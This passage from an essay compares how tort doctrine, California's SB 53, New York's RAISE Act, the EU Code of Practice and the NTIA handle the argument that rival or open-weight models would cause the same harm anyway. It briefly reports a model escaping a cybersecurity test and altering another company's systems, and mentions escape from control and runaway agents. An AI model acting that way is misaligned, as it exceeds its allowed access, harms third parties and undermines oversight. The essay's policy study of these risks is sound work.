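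Williams and colleagues use an invented asbestos case to show how this works with more parties. A worker has jobs at five mines, none of which protects him, and exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma. Each mine's operator can argue that the other four mines would have made him ill anyway. Under the NESS test, each mine is a cause, because its dust and the dust from one other mine are enough together to cause the disease, and neither is enough alone. Williams and colleagues note that courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five operators liable.

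Parfit's 1984 principle also looks at sets of acts, but it picks out the smallest group who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. Exposure at one mine is harmless in this example, so four owners would have had to protect the worker. The NESS test identifies ten pairs of mines that were enough to cause the disease, while Parfit's principle identifies five groups of four that could have prevented it. Every mine belongs to some of the pairs and some of the groups, so every mine is involved under both approaches.

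Parfit's principle and the NESS test give different results when rivals are ready to act but haven't. Suppose one developer publishes a dangerous model while four others stand ready to publish the same thing. Parfit's principle gives little basis for blaming the developer that published. The NESS test counts only conditions that actually existed, which include the published model but not the releases the rivals could have made. Under that test, the developer's release is a cause of every attack that relied on it. By the same reasoning, a fifth release that no attacker uses causes no attacks, however dangerous the model is.

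What would have happened otherwise can still affect how much a defendant pays. In a 1932 New Hampshire case, a boy lost his balance on a bridge, grabbed an electric company's wire and died of the shock. The court held that if he would have fallen to his death anyway, the company owed almost nothing for the loss of his life, because he had only moments to live. This is close to the formula for counterfactual difference, which subtracts one outcome from the other. But the other danger in this case was an accidental fall, and courts are generally less willing to reduce damages when the other danger is another wrongdoer.

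### California and New York

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, similarly distinguishes between kinds of substitute. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and requires companies with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework, follow it and report on how they assess "catastrophic risk". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of the law, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident of one of three kinds: expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control.

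A model can materially contribute to a disaster that would have happened without it, so the definition doesn't use a but-for test. Two companies with equally dangerous models both have a catastrophic risk to assess. Meta's old "critical" threshold may not have covered either model.

The law excludes information that a model gives out if people can already get it in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is, roughly, any general-purpose AI model trained on broad data, whatever its size.

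Suppose a company's model explains how to carry out a difficult step in making a pathogen. The risk from that information doesn't count if a textbook or public web page contains much the same explanation, but it does if the only other source is a rival's chatbot or a free Chinese model. This distinction makes sense for a law that covers a whole industry. If availability from rivals' models also exempted a company, the risk from a capability would stop counting as soon as two companies had it, even though more people could then misuse it.

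California's earlier bill, SB 1047, was looser. *My takes on SB 1047*, a forum post, quotes the bill as excluding information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than a "covered" model or a derivative of one. The bill covered only very expensive models, so a developer could have been excused if a capable smaller model provided the same information. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

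SB 53's exclusion is also narrower than it may look. It applies only to information, so a company can't use it to dismiss the risk that its model will attack computer networks by itself, even if hacking tools are easy to find. And a model that collects scattered facts and corrects a beginner's mistakes gives help that no web page offers in similar form. However, the law leaves unclear whether a public forum counts as a source other than a foundation model when somebody posts a chatbot's answer there.

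Rivals' behaviour can still affect what a company does under SB 53. The law lets companies set their own danger thresholds and decide how strong their protections should be, then requires them to do what they have published. A company could therefore keep a competitor clause in its framework, as long as it assessed catastrophic risk by the state's definition and didn't mislead anyone about that risk.

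New York's RAISE Act now has the same definition and exclusion. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The remaining differences are mostly practical. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents in New York, compared with 15 days in California. New York's penalties are up to $3 million for repeat violations, compared with $1 million in California.

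*RTFB the RAISE Act* quotes an earlier version of the act, under which harm inflicted by another person counted as a result of the developer's activities only if those activities were a "substantial factor" in causing it and the other person's conduct was a foreseeable consequence. American judges have used "substantial factor" in cases like the merging fires, where the but-for test fails. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, drops this rule and says instead that nothing in the act stops a large developer from arguing that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible. A developer could point to the criminal or a rival's model, but the act doesn't say that the argument should succeed.

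Neither state's law forbids a company from publishing dangerous weights, though both define deployment to include making a model available for copying or modification, which covers publishing weights. New York's act gives victims no right to sue under it but doesn't affect their rights under other laws. A victim who sued a developer there would therefore have to rely on ordinary negligence law, including the rules about fires and dust.

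### Europe's Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including help with biological weapons and large cyberattacks. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Code treats comparisons with other models differently depending on whether the developer is securing a model against theft or reducing the model's risks to the public.

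Its sixth commitment covers security against theft and leaks. A model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. An equally capable model isn't exempt, and a rival's closed model doesn't count for the comparison. The reasoning is the same as for Google DeepMind's clause on theft. However, each powerful open release lifts the security commitment from every weaker model. The exemption also includes no method for comparing models with different strengths. A company's model might be worse than GLM-5.3 at hacking but better at biology, so a thief could have a good reason to steal it.

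The Code's fifth commitment covers safety measures such as refusals and filters and has no such exemption. Companies must make the risks from their own model acceptable, and their measures must be robust enough for the way they release it, including against fine-tuning. One of the Code's examples of a safety measure is not publishing a model's weights at first.

The Code also allows a company to do less testing in some respects if its model is as safe as a "safe reference model", which can be a competitor's. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code appeared or have passed a full assessment that found its risks acceptable. The company must also know a great deal about it and have no good reason to think its risks unacceptable. By contrast, companies use competitor clauses when a rival is dangerous.

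Williams and colleagues, one of whom helped draft the Code, think it seems to permit comparison with open models for security risks but is less clear about safety risks. The uncertainty arises because, under the Code, companies write and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk and must gather information about other models on the market. A company might argue that a risk is acceptable, or doesn't really stem from its own model, because a rival already creates the same risk. I think this reading is strained, because the drafters wrote an exemption for weaker models into the security commitment but not the safety one, and because the conditions for reference models would be rather pointless if a company could rely on a dangerous rival.

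### From monitoring open weights to exempting them

In 2024 the NTIA counted far more things as substitutes. In a report President Biden had ordered on powerful models with openly available weights, the agency considered only risks greater than those from each of three alternatives: comparable closed models, other technology and less powerful AI, and open-weight models that people could already download.

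| Rule | Web page | Rival's closed model | Rival's open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Counts as a substitute | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Counts | Counts only if not "covered" | Counts only if not "covered" |
| EU Code, security | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Counts if it is more capable |
| EU Code, safety | No exemption | Less testing if the rival is safe | Less testing if the rival is safe |
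| NTIA's 2024 analysis | Counts | Counts | Counts if already published |

The NTIA was asking whether the government should restrict open weights. A restriction can't remove models people have already downloaded, so it was reasonable not to count those models when estimating the benefit of a restriction. SB 53 determines which dangers a company has to examine and disclose, and examining a danger can be useful even if the company's rivals also create it. The NTIA's third condition would mostly exclude GLM-5.3's skill at finding flaws, which an existing open model nearly matched, but not its skill at building exploits.

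The agency concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restrictions. It advised the government to monitor open-weight models and be ready to act if the danger grew. But the agency acknowledged that evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might appear only after its release, which is too late for an open one.

By 2026 the US federal government was reviewing advanced models before release under an officially voluntary programme. MacCarthy (2026) reports in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that open-weight models were apparently exempt. He attributes this partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and a group of smaller technology companies, which feared a ban on Chinese open models. He also opposes such a ban, but sees no reason to let a company escape review by publishing its weights. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had got out of a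 cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems, and Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2.

Defenders of the exemption say that reviewing an open model is pointless because criminals can strip out its safeguards. MacCarthy replies that people can get round the safeguards on closed models too. That is true, but he ignores the control that a closed model's developer keeps. The Muse Spark incident gives him a better argument. Most people will run an open model roughly as published, so testing can prevent accidents among ordinary users even if it does nothing to stop a terrorist.

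MacCarthy also wants the government to ban open models that fail their review. The usual objection is that a ban would make no difference because criminals abroad would download the weights anyway. He answers that most people get such models from sites like Hugging Face or run them on large cloud services, and American law can reach both. A ban would therefore probably keep a model from many unskilled criminals, but much less reliably from a foreign intelligence agency. It would also take the model away from law-abiding defenders, which would have left a company in Hugging Face's position in July worse off.

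Congress had not settled the matter by early December. It had three major proposals before it, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026): the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. That rule fits harm caused by a runaway agent better than harm caused by a criminal who deliberately misuses published weights.

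None of these proposals is law, and it is still unsettled whether an eventual law will cover open-weight models. A law that exempted them would leave out the releases for which prior approval matters most, because a regulator's mistake is hardest to correct for open-weight models.

### What liability can tell us about wrongdoing

Courts can make people pay for harm that would have happened anyway, partly to compensate victims and discourage carelessness. Either aim can justify liability without showing that the defendant's act made anything worse, so these rulings don't refute the no-difference argument.

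Suppose two factories stand on a river, and each can install a filter for 10. If one or both go without, the damage to the river is 100. When both skip the filter, a strict but-for test makes neither liable, because the other's waste would have done the damage anyway. A factory that expects its neighbour to skip the filter can therefore skip its own. If courts instead make careless factories share the damages, a factory without a filter pays 50, or 100 if its neighbour has installed one. Both factories will then spend the 10, and the river stays clean. An act-consequentialist can support this rule while believing that a second careless factory does no extra harm.

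SB 53 doesn't count rivals' models, and the same reasoning supports this. A company often can't change what its competitors do, but a legislature can set rules for all of them. The argument that "others will do it anyway" is therefore weaker for a legislature than for a company, though it still has some force when the others are abroad.

The fire and asbestos cases also involved defendants who had already done something wrong. The Wisconsin railway was careless with its sparks, and the employers had failed to protect their workers. The courts had to decide whether these defendants should pay for a particular loss. When a developer publishes a model that others already supply, the dispute is usually about whether the developer did anything wrong at all, and a rule about causation can't settle that.

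Under negligence law, following common industry practice doesn't always protect a defendant. In 1932 an American appeals court heard a case about two tugs that lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An AI company that matched a careless rival's safeguards might likewise be unable to use the rival's carelessness as a defence. Williams and colleagues add that a company that installs safeguards and later weakens them would struggle to claim that it couldn't have foreseen the harm, because it had already acknowledged the risk.

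Courts can be stricter about causation when the aim is to punish. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), a man had sold heroin to a user who died after taking it along with other drugs. Experts couldn't say that the user would have lived without the heroin. The Supreme Court overturned the extra punishment for causing a death because the law required proof that he would have. The justices left open whether that requirement applies when a drug would have been enough to kill by itself. The dealer was still guilty of selling heroin, and would have been even if another dealer on the same street had been selling it too.

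Criminal law often treats supplying something dangerous as an offence in itself, much as an agent-relative constraint in ethics rules out an act even if someone else would do it anyway. Lawmakers also have practical reasons for this. A prosecutor can prove a sale far more easily than prove that it contributed to a death, and the ban would be impossible to enforce if dealers could escape conviction because buyers had other suppliers.
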